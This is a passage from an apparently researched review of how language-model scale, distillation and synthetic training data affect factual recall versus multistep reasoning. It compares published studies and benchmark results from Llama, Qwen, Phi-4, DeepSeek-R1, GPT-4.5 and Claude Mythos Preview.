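The experiment shows how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and text, but not that models stop improving at code as they grow. Its largest budget was only about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's, and the differences shrank as budgets increased. The best model size for general text varied by more than 30 percent at the smallest budget, depending on whether the researchers measured the loss on web pages or on code, and by more than 10 percent at the three largest budgets.

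### Answering at once and answering in steps

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, separated the two abilities by asking each question twice. The first time, the model had to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. The second time, it could write out its reasoning first. They took accuracy on the immediate answers as the measure of knowledge and the difference between the two scores as the measure of reasoning:

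reasoning gain = accuracy with written steps − accuracy without them

The table shows their results for Llama 3 models on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions that Du and colleagues also used.

| Parameters | Immediate answers correct | Correct with written steps | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.1 points |
| 3 billion | 52.4% | 55.9% | 3.5 points |
| 8 billion | 60.3% | 65.7% | 5.4 points |
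| 70 billion | 81.1% | 82.4% | 1.3 points |

By this measure, knowledge keeps growing with model size, while reasoning levels off beyond about 8 billion parameters and even declines. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models show a similar pattern, with gains of 4.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.5 at 32 billion. The paper's conclusion states that scaling helps reasoning more than knowledge, but its abstract and data support the opposite.

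Written reasoning can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one. After reasoning, the smallest Llama model replaced 53 percent of its correct immediate answers with wrong ones, compared with 17 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7 percent for the largest. The share of wrong answers corrected varied much less, at 29, 40 and 38 percent in the same order. Yang and colleagues conclude that scale makes reasoning much more prudent but only moderately more intelligent.

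The separation of knowledge from reasoning is not sound, because a model can also reason without writing anything down. Each token passes through all the layers of the network, 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 80 in the largest, and each layer can do part of a calculation. If a larger model solves a sum this way before it writes anything, Yang and colleagues count the improvement as knowledge. As the model gets better at this, written reasoning has fewer errors left to correct.

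The mathematics questions show how much this matters. The last two columns of the next table, calculated from Yang and colleagues' results, give the gain from reasoning as a share of the wrong immediate answers.

| Subject | 8 billion: at once / in steps | 70 billion: at once / in steps | Errors removed, 8 billion | Errors removed, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 47% / 84% | 78% / 93% | 70% | 68% |
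| High school mathematics | 40% / 65% | 56% / 83% | 42% | 61% |
| College mathematics | 31% / 40% | 53% / 67% | 13% | 30% |
| Abstract algebra | 33% / 35% | 61% / 71% | 3% | 26% |

In elementary mathematics, the gain from written reasoning fell from 37 points in the smaller model to 15 in the larger one, although the larger model was better with and without written steps. In the other three subjects, written reasoning removed a larger share of the larger model's errors than of the smaller model's. The last two rows are based on only 100 questions each, but they do not suggest that reasoning stops improving at 8 billion parameters.

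A lack of remaining errors does not fully explain why the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 1.5 points from written steps. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model of the same size with additional training in reasoning, gained 7.9 points. Its immediate answers were slightly worse, so it had more errors to correct, but it also corrected a larger share of them (55 percent, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model). The ordinary model's developers could therefore improve it without adding parameters.

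### Sorting tests into two groups

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified whole tests in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, running 16 open models on 24 tests. They called a test knowledge-centric if most of its questions mainly require recalling or checking a fact, and reasoning-centric if most require combining or transforming information. The second definition is close to depth as used here. Within model families, knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores. The researchers describe the knowledge gain in Google's Gemma 3 family as substantial and the reasoning gain as modest.

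The tests were sorted into knowledge and reasoning by hand, and several fit both groups. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was counted as reasoning, although it also requires a lot of specialist knowledge. The scale also makes the gains in knowledge and reasoning hard to compare. Scores were averaged within each group, then rescaled so that the worst average became 0 and the best became 1. A gain therefore looks smaller if the weakest and strongest models in that group are far apart.

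The original scores for Gemma 3 show no clear difference between the two groups. The table lists six of the tests, ordered by the smallest model's score. The last column, again calculated from the scores, shows the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's errors that disappeared at 27 billion.

| Test | Group | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (competition mathematics) | Reasoning | 37.3% | 53.0% | 60.5% | 37% |
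| MRI-MCQA (medical imaging) | Knowledge | 41.4% | 56.1% | 60.9% | 33% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | Knowledge | 43.4% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 31% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | Reasoning | 73.2% | 84.2% | 87.8% | 54% |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | Reasoning | 81.4% | 89.2% | 92.7% | 61% |
| SciQ (school science) | Knowledge | 86.8% | 93.5% | 95.3% | 64% |

On these tests, improvement with model size depends more on difficulty than on whether the test measures knowledge or reasoning. Larger models made about a third fewer errors on hard tests of both kinds and more than 60 percent fewer on the two easiest. Scores on the easy tests rose by the fewest percentage points because they were already near the maximum. One exception to this pattern is a yes-or-no test of whether an answer contains made-up facts, which the researchers class as a knowledge test. The score on it fell from 46.9 to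 44.1 percent.

Low scores can also hide progress. The reasoning average includes four years of the AIME, a difficult high school math competition with 30 problems a year. Many of the smaller models solved none in a given year, so the test cannot show whether one reasons better than another.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a difference between knowledge and reasoning inside the models. The share of internal values close to zero in the lower layers varied from test to test, but it did not differ significantly between the knowledge tests and the reasoning tests. The variation between tests shrank when every prompt ended with the same word.

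They found a clearer difference when they trained a simple classifier to read the correct option from a model's internal state before it answered. On SciQ, the classifier did much better than always choosing the most common option. On MathQA and LogiQA, which require calculation and logic, it barely beat that baseline in two of the three models. This gives some support to treating the tests differently, since a recalled fact should be available before the model starts writing, while the result of a calculation may not be. But the comparison covered only four tests, and only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

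Another experiment casts doubt on what multiple-choice scores measure. It replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell by a median of 35 percentage points, on mathematics as well as science questions. A correct choice therefore often depends on recognizing the right option, which models can sometimes do without deriving the answer.

### How larger models solve harder problems

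*Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) tested models on harder problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming, on which even the larger models scored well below 100 percent. Qwen3-32B solved 65.8 percent of the problems and Qwen3-8B solved 59.4 percent. OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B solved 66.9 and 59.5 percent. These gaps of 6 to 7 points are evidence that size still helps on difficult problems beyond 8 billion parameters.

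To find out why, the researchers ran each model ten times on every problem. They kept the 115 problems for the Qwen models and 106 for the GPT-OSS models on which the larger model's success rate was at least 60 percentage points higher. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the larger model's correct solutions with the smaller model's incorrect ones and described the larger model's advantages. Software grouped these descriptions by similarity, and GPT-5.2 named the groups.

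Many of the groups shared a pattern that Lin and Huang call constraint-guided reasoning. The larger model worked out what conditions any answer had to meet, including unstated ones, and used them to rule out possibilities and check intermediate results. The smaller model more often tried individual cases. It usually made its first error when translating the problem into mathematical form or carrying out the solution, rather than when reading the question.

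This is a plausible description of deeper reasoning, but the method could hardly have found any other kind of advantage. The researchers told Gemini which solution was correct and asked it to describe the smaller model's "specific reasoning failure" and to name universal reasoning skills, without details of the problem. If a smaller model failed because it did not know a theorem, Gemini would probably have reported a failure to transform the problem. One of the groups for GPT-OSS includes the use of recognized theorems, which is partly a matter of knowledge. The researchers also did not examine problems on which the smaller model did better, so they cannot show that constraint-guided reasoning is specific to larger models.

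Anderson (2026) proposes in *The Geometry of Thought* that scale reorganizes reasoning in some fields and leaves it unchanged in others. A model's internal state at the end of a prompt is a list of several thousand numbers. Anderson counted the independent directions needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in these states across many prompts. Between Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the count fell from 501 to 274 for law, stayed at 501 for mathematics and hardly changed for science (237 and 235). For code, it fell from 115 to 92, and the states formed more distinct clusters.

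Anderson interprets the change in law as the model settling on a standard way of reasoning. The evidence for this is weak:

- Anderson measured the count before the model had written any reasoning. The legal task was to sort Supreme Court opinions into 14 subject areas, which may require little argument.
- Law in the smaller model and mathematics in both models have exactly the same count, 501, and the same ratio of overall to local dimensions, 9.82. Anderson does not explain this coincidence, and the discussion gives a ratio of about 1.1 for law in the smaller model.
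- The code dataset has only 164 problems, so the count for code could not have exceeded 163 in either model.

The study measures how internal states are arranged, not how well the models reason. Its count for mathematics did not change between the two model sizes, but Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on high school mathematics rose from 65 to 83 percent between Llama models of the same sizes.

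### Small models with larger teachers

The studies that compare released models share another problem. Developers trained some of the smaller models partly on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. These include Qwen3-8B, the two smaller Gemma 2 models and the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. If distillation transfers problem-solving skill more easily than facts, a small model trained this way will reason almost as well as a large one but know much less. Comparing the two would then underestimate how much size matters when a model learns to reason from ordinary text.

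Current models score near the maximum on many reasoning tests but not on tests of obscure facts, which biases the comparison in the same direction. Roberts and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own models and measuring loss, but their models had at most 8 billion parameters. The largest model in any of these comparisons had 120 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest open models that Li tested for factual recall. The evidence that scale improves knowledge more than reasoning is therefore stronger for small models than for the leading ones.

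### Which documents an answer depends on

Knowledge and reasoning also depend on the training text in different ways. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how individual documents affected the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Measuring this directly would mean removing a document, retraining the model and seeing how the probability of its answer changed. That would take far too much computation, so they used gradients to estimate the effect for 5 million documents, a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens of the training text.

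Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations. For each model, the researchers chose types of mathematical problem that it already solved at least 80 percent of the time.

For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next. The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the smaller model's questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. This difference does not show an effect of model size, because only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models.

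For mathematics, a document that helped with one problem usually helped with others of the same type with different numbers. This held in three of the four combinations of model and task. The 500 most influential documents almost never contained the answer, even when other documents in the sample did. For most of the slope questions, the top 100 documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code. Each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, relative to the information in the answer.

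Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn general procedures from many demonstrations instead of looking up stored solutions. This fits the finding that learning code takes a lot of data, because each further demonstration adds a little to the same procedure. However, the evidence covers only simple mathematics, and they did not find procedures that carried over between types of problem.

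A problem can be far rarer than the skill that solves it. A particular slope question, like a particular long sum, may be new even though thousands of pages demonstrate the method. To predict from frequency when a model will learn to calculate slopes, a researcher would therefore have to count demonstrations of the method rather than occurrences of the question.

Learning even a common procedure can require a larger model. The slope task qualified for both of Cohere's models, but linear equations qualified only for the larger one, apparently because the smaller one did not solve them reliably. Both models had seen exactly the same examples of linear equations, which are ordinary school mathematics. Frequency in the training text therefore cannot explain the difference, though the smaller model might have learned the method if it had seen more examples.

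## Small models that match larger ones

Some small models now match much larger ones from a year or two earlier on reasoning tests. Developers have taught small models many skills by giving them more examples, and the same approach might have taught Cohere's smaller model linear equations. If more examples were enough, these skills appeared first in larger models because ordinary text rarely uses them, and size only made up for that rarity. But developers changed more than the number of examples, so other changes may explain some of the gains, and the same small models still recall far fewer obscure facts than the larger ones.

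### Text written for training

Developers can make a skill more common in the training data by selecting text that uses it (curated data) or by having a language model write such text (synthetic data). In *TinyGSM* (2023), models with 1.3 billion parameters solved 81.5 percent of the math word problems in GSM8K after training on synthetic problems.

Microsoft uses both methods in its Phi series. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, 40 percent of them synthetic. To make the synthetic text, the team picked out web pages, books and code with a lot of reasoning and had language models turn them into exercises, discussions and worked solutions. They also collected questions and had a model answer each one several times. They discarded a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too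 hard or ambiguous if none did. Phi-4 trained on the synthetic text about 14 times and on the filtered web pages about once.

Step-by-step problem solving therefore made up a far larger share of Phi-4's training data than of the web, but facts such as a small town's founding date did not. The results reflect this. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the larger OpenAI model that served as its teacher, by 5.5 points on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and by 5.8 points on competition mathematics. On SimpleQA, which tests short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong, which lowers this score, but the model could rarely have answered them correctly anyway.

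Abdin and colleagues tested the effect of training text more directly by training a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic data. They compared it with Phi-3-medium, an earlier model of about the same size that had also been trained on ordinary web pages. The new model scored 4.9 points higher on competition mathematics but 14.8 points lower on trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half of its training text, the trivia gap shrank to 7.7 points.

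### Solutions copied from a larger model

A developer can also distill a larger model, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. Its students were open models from the Qwen and Llama families. *RLKD* (2025) reports that one of them was trained on 800,000 samples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a high school math competition, and answered 62.1 percent of GPQA questions correctly.

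People rarely publish their false starts and checks, so few solutions on the web include them. Distillation raises the share of such solutions in the training text from a tiny fraction to a majority, at a stage when little else competes for the student's parameters.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models in two phases. The smaller models, called students, first trained on answers written by larger models, called teachers. The students then wrote their own answers, and training moved the probabilities they gave to each token closer to a teacher's. This second phase trains the student on situations that arise in its own answers, and a full set of probabilities carries more information than a single correct token.

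Later training can matter much more than size. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a revised version of the same size, both answering without a separate reasoning phase. The revised model scored 47.4 percent on the 2025 AIME, up from 19.1, and 62.0 percent on GPQA, up from 41.7. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored only 20.9 percent on the AIME and 39.3 percent on GPQA.

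### Reasoning and recall side by side

The table shows GPQA scores that the research group Epoch AI collected alongside accuracy on Li's questions about obscure facts. Epoch AI's scores differ slightly from those that developers published.

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA | Li's factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 36% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 58% | 43% |
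| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 32 billion | 62% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | April 2025 | 15 billion | 60% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 31% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | undisclosed | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | undisclosed | 67% | 77% |

The three newer small models scored 22 to 26 points higher than Gemma 2 27B on GPQA, but almost the same on Li's questions. GPT-4 did little better on GPQA than the 25 percent expected from guessing, but it recalled far more facts than any of the small models.

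The gap in recall comes from the rarer facts. On Li's two easiest tiers, Phi-4 and GPT-4o scored within about 2 points of each other. On tier 4, GPT-4o answered 80 percent correctly and Phi-4 only 26 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 percent on that tier, and its 32-billion-parameter student scored 24 percent. The student had learned much of its teacher's method but few of its facts. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 57 percent overall, the same as an ordinary Llama 3.3 model of that size, so training on the teacher's solutions apparently added hardly any facts there either.

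Much of the knowledge GPQA requires is the kind found in science textbooks, which curated training sets favor. A small model can learn a lot of physics without learning obscure facts, such as when a particular bridge opened.

### How quickly small models catch up

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tracks "capability density", a model's abilities per parameter. It measures density only relative to other models, using common benchmarks, because nobody can measure ability on an absolute scale. Li says density doubles about every 3.5 months, which would mean more than a 1,000-fold increase in three years. But Li's own example, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, implies only a tenfold gain, which is reason for some caution about the exact rate.

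The difference between kinds of test is clearer than the rate. Li estimated how much the scores of open models rose each month at a fixed size, using results that developers had published:

| Test | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.8 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.6 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.03 points |

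Some of the gain on GPQA comes from extra computation during answering, which a score per parameter doesn't count. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. On the math competition that Abdin and colleagues used as a test, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote four times as many tokens as Phi-4.

Epoch AI found that in August 2025, the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent on GPQA in July 2025, close to the 75 percent that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, such a card can now run models about as good as the best ones from December 2025 to June 2026. The lag is unlikely to have shrunk below four months, because Epoch AI also found that the best open models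 of any size have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

Claims about models that run on phones rest on less evidence. Tunguz (2026) writes in *Pocket Power* that one such model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, matches GPT-4o, which was released 23 months earlier. The comparison seems to depend mainly on one coding test.

Small models from 2026 still trail flagships that are several years old in factual recall. Gemma 4 31B answered 47 percent of Li's questions correctly, half a percentage point more than Gemma 3 27B had a year earlier. Qwen3.5-27B reached 52 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 62 percent.

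### What a small model's success implies

A small model may fail to learn a skill that a large model learns from ordinary text, yet learn it from text in which the skill is common. The small model must have had room for the skill, so it apparently failed at first because it saw too few examples. Huang and colleagues found this pattern with their planted tasks, where the conclusion is safe because they changed only how often the tasks appeared.

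Phi-4 and the distilled models show that a network of their size can hold the skills they learned. They are weaker evidence that rarity was the obstacle, because synthetic text also makes problems easier to learn. Abdin and colleagues give the example of a written solution that opens with its final answer. A model trained on it has to predict the answer all at once, which is too hard for people and models alike. In a synthetic solution, each step follows from the ones before it, so the model can learn a hard problem as a series of easier steps. The researchers also found that rewriting the arguments in a text as questions and answers could make it far more effective for training. Since the content was much the same, frequency alone probably does not explain the improvement.

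This resembles the composite parity task, which networks learned only alongside its simpler subtasks. A skill that small models learn from worked solutions may have been rare in ordinary text, or common but with the steps left out.

Size also continues to matter when the examples are the same. The scores of DeepSeek's Qwen students, which *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists, differ more on the harder test:

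| Student's parameters | MATH-500 (competition problems) | AIME 2024 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% |
| 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% |
| 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% |

The smallest student scored nearly as well as the largest on MATH-500 but solved less than half as many AIME problems, even though it started from a model with additional training in mathematics, which should have narrowed the gap. Rarity cannot easily explain this difference, because all four students learned from the same teacher's solutions. Further reinforcement learning raised the smallest student's AIME score from 28.9 to 43.1 percent, so the original score was not the limit for a network of that size.

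Larger students also need fewer examples. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) mentions one distillation training set with 3.2 million solutions and another, s1K, with only 1,000. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on s1K still beat OpenAI's o1-preview in competition mathematics. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's students with Qwen models of several sizes trained on s1K.

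| Parameters | GPQA, 1,000 examples | GPQA, DeepSeek's student | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, DeepSeek's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18% | 40% | 7% | 40% |
| 7 billion | 17% | 52% | 10% | 37% |
| 14 billion | 41% | 56% | 23% | 59% |
| 32 billion | 60% | 60% | 37% | 83% |

On GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter model did as well with 1,000 examples as with DeepSeek's much larger set. It probably had most of the necessary skills from pretraining, and the examples mainly got it to use them. The smaller models needed far more examples. We would expect this trade-off between size and frequency from the results on the planted tasks. However, the figures are rough because the AIME has only 30 problems a year and the starting models differed. Two of the GPQA scores are also below chance, which suggests that those models failed to finish or format some answers.

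### Whether the teacher had to be large

A small model trained to copy a large one is weak evidence that size is unnecessary, because the large model had to be trained first. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly argued in 2024 that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because large models are needed to rewrite the training data.

To test how much the teacher contributes, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. This model solved 47.0 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, while the distilled student of the same size solved 72.6 percent. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

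Small models can also learn a lot without a reasoning model as a teacher. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before any reasoning model whose solutions could have leaked into its training text. After this training, the model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, well ahead of GPT-4o. Phi-4 outscored its teacher in science and mathematics, which copying the teacher would not by itself explain.

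The reply is therefore right that a large model may be the most efficient, or even the only practical, way to find a method that ordinary text seldom demonstrates. A much smaller model can then store and apply that method. This fits the view that late skills are rare, because large models learn better from few examples, but it fits equally well if the method is common but hard to find. In either case, a small model cannot gain a skill through distillation if no teacher has it.

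### Contaminated and narrow tests

A small model may score well because its training text contained the test questions. To rule this out, Abdin and colleagues gave Phi-4 the American high school math competitions of November 2024, which took place after they had finished collecting data. Phi-4 outscored models of its own size and much larger ones, including GPT-4o, so leaked questions do not explain its math results.

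Narrow targeting is a better explanation for part of Phi-4's success. Microsoft's researchers also wrote PhiBench, a set of original questions that covers a wider range of tasks, such as finding errors in proofs and debugging code. GPT-4o scored 72.4 on it and Phi-4 scored 56.2, slightly less than GPT-4o mini. The researchers had used PhiBench to guide Phi-4's development, so if anything the test should have favored their model. Phi-4 was also 22 points behind GPT-4o at following detailed instructions, and it could conclude that 9.9 is smaller than 9.11.

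Epoch AI likewise warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so these models may lag by more than 6 to 12 months in ordinary use. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models, with no limit on size, trailed the best closed models by four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on eight benchmarks whose questions are private. Small models may also be further behind on private tests, but these figures do not show by how much.

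### Whether the skill carries over

A skill learned from synthetic problems may work only on similar ones. An early 350-million-parameter model in *TinyGSM* solved more than 87 percent of synthetic questions but only about half of the real GSM8K test. The gap overstates how poorly the skill transferred, because the researchers had kept only synthetic questions with consistent answers to check against, and these were mostly easy. With more varied data and a larger network, the 1.3-billion-parameter models later closed much of the gap, scoring 81.5 percent on the real test.

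In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning of Qwen3-32B with that of five smaller Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A language model read pairs of solutions to the same question and listed their differences. A simple classifier then used these differences to predict which model had written a new solution. It was right 80 to 93 percent of the time for the smallest model and less often for models closer in size to Qwen3-32B.

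On GPQA, Qwen3-32B recalled relevant knowledge, checked whether a method suited the problem and kept track of its argument more reliably than the smaller models did. The smaller models often evaluated the same information repeatedly. Some applied the wrong scientific theory or switched between hypotheses until their reasoning became confused. Distillation had evidently taught them to write long solutions but did not give them all of the larger model's judgment.

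Some of this is habit rather than a lack of capacity. Chen and colleagues had the small models summarize their own reasoning, add or remove steps based on which kinds usually accompanied correct answers, and then rewrite the solution. This raised GPQA accuracy by 3.3 to 5.7 percent for the models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse, apparently because summarizing had already damaged its reasoning. No larger model helped with the editing, so better training could presumably produce the same improvement. Chen and colleagues do not claim that size caused the differences they found, because the models' training also differed.

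A model can also apply reasoning it learned in one subject to another, and bring habits from the first subject with it. ByteDance trained Seed-Coder-8B to reason only about code. On competition mathematics, it usually calculated much as Qwen3-8B did, but in 20 percent of cases it wrote a Python function to solve the problem. Qwen3-8B used anything like code in only 2 percent of cases, when the question contained code.

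### A small "cognitive core"

In 2025, Karpathy proposed building a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that trades most encyclopedic knowledge for better reasoning. It would run continuously on a personal computer, look up facts and pass difficult questions to larger models. In his example, the model has not memorized the exact date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it recognizes the name and can look up the date.

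Li's results support part of this idea. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures and those that handle language. Better training has let models store procedures in fewer parameters, but not facts, so leaving out facts saves space that is hard to save in any other way. Phi-4 and the distilled models already combine strong reasoning with a limited memory for facts.

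These models have far more than a few billion parameters, however, and nobody deliberately stripped them of knowledge. Models trained only on synthetic text made up more facts, so Abdin and colleagues kept knowledge-rich web pages in Phi-4's training data even though a mixture with more synthetic text scored slightly higher on average. Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when someone asks about a person with a plausible name. The researchers expect a search engine to reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

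It is also unclear how much knowledge a core could do without. When a small Qwen3 model applies the wrong theory to a physics problem, a search tool helps only if the model has some indication that another theory exists. Even in Karpathy's example, the model has to recognize the name William the Conqueror. A core would need at least a rough knowledge of what it could look up across many subjects, and nobody has measured how many parameters that takes.

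Depth may also be a limit, because DeepSeek's students differed most on the hardest problems at about the size Karpathy has in mind. The revised 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 more than doubled its predecessor's AIME score, which suggests that developers have not yet reached that limit. Huang and colleagues propose that models learn general methods by remembering individual examples. If so, this is less of an obstacle for a core than for a model trained on ordinary text, because a larger teacher can learn the method first and write it out.

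## What two larger flagship models added: GPT-4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Small models now come close to much larger ones on reasoning tests but still recall far fewer facts. Two flagship models suggest opposite answers about what developers gain from scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, recalled many more facts than its predecessor but did worse at mathematics than a small reasoning model, and OpenAI removed it from its API within five months. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was so good at breaking into computer systems that Anthropic did not release it to the public.

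### What GPT-4.5 knew and what it could work out

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presents the model mainly as a step forward in pretraining, rather than in the reasoning training used for o1 and o3-mini. GPT‑4.5 was OpenAI's largest model, and it answered without reasoning first.

OpenAI did not disclose how large GPT-4.5 was. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than tenfold. Read literally, this means it needed less compute for the same result, not that it used ten times as much. The announcement credits more compute, more data and a better design, so this advance in pretraining did not come from size alone.

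| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

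The small reasoning model o3-mini solved more than twice as many AIME problems as GPT-4.5 but correctly answered less than a quarter as many factual questions. On the two programming tests, o3-mini was well ahead on one and well behind on the other. GPT-4.5's lead in factual knowledge was largest on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, where it answered 78 percent correctly, compared with 55 percent for o1 and 28 percent for GPT-4o.

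OpenAI also reported fewer hallucinations. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 61.8 percent for GPT-4o (59.8 percent according to Data Phoenix) to 37.1 percent for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's right and wrong answers add up to 99.6 percent, so it almost never declined to answer. It therefore made fewer mistakes because it knew more rather than because it was more cautious. By the same calculation, o1 left about 9 percent of the questions unanswered.

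GPT-4.5's AIME score was nearly four times GPT-4o's, although its pretraining loss on OpenAI's code was only 0.028 nats lower. This is some of the best evidence from a flagship model that pretraining improves multistep reasoning as well as factual knowledge.

But such a jump could come from greater reliability at each step, without a new kind of reasoning. If a problem takes 50 steps, raising reliability per step from 95.4 to 98 percent raises the success rate from about 9 to about 36 percent. Interconnects argues that many apparently new abilities are improvements in this kind of robustness.

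A reader's comment on that post lists three reasons why a model might fail at 1 percent of steps. It may make random mistakes, face various steps that are too difficult, or lack one ability that it needs repeatedly. More pretraining should help with the first two, while targeted training may be enough for the third. The commenter suggests that o1's extra training gave models of GPT-4's generation one such missing ability. That would explain how o3-mini could solve most AIME problems despite having learned so few facts.

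### Price, reception and withdrawal

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price. It called GPT-4.5 "very large and compute-intensive" and said it was not a replacement for GPT-4o. On the day of release, OpenAI said it might stop offering the model to developers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", as *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports. In the first version of the system card, OpenAI stated that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. It scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the developer interface in July and pointed developers to GPT-4.1, which was much cheaper.

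The withdrawal suggests that the model was poor value for money, not that it lacked ability. A model can know more than any competitor and still not be worth 30 times the price for most tasks, especially when a cheap model with a search tool can find many of the same facts.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview improved most

The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview doesn't disclose the model's parameter count or how much text and compute were used to train it. The main public hint about its size is the price. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software, pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Larger models cost more to run, but a company can also charge more for a better product in limited supply, so the claim that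 Mythos Preview is a much larger model is an inference.

The next table compares the two releases on similar tests, again with the share of the older model's errors that the newer one removed.

| Test | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Errors removed | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 81.5% to 85.1% | 19% | 91.1% to 92.7% | 18% |
| GPQA | 53.6% to 71.4% | 38% | 91.3% to 94.5% | 37% |
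| Competition mathematics | 9.3% to 36.7% (AIME) | 30% | 42.3% to 97.6% (USAMO) | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% to 38.0% | 11% | 80.8% to 93.9% | 68% |

The two steps look similar on the exam and science questions but very different on mathematics and programming. One possible explanation is that both models gained a similar amount of knowledge from pretraining, while Mythos Preview also had much more reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. The similarity on the exam and science questions may also be a coincidence, because the Claude models started much closer to the maximum score, where a few faulty questions can hide progress. The mathematics results also come from two different competitions.

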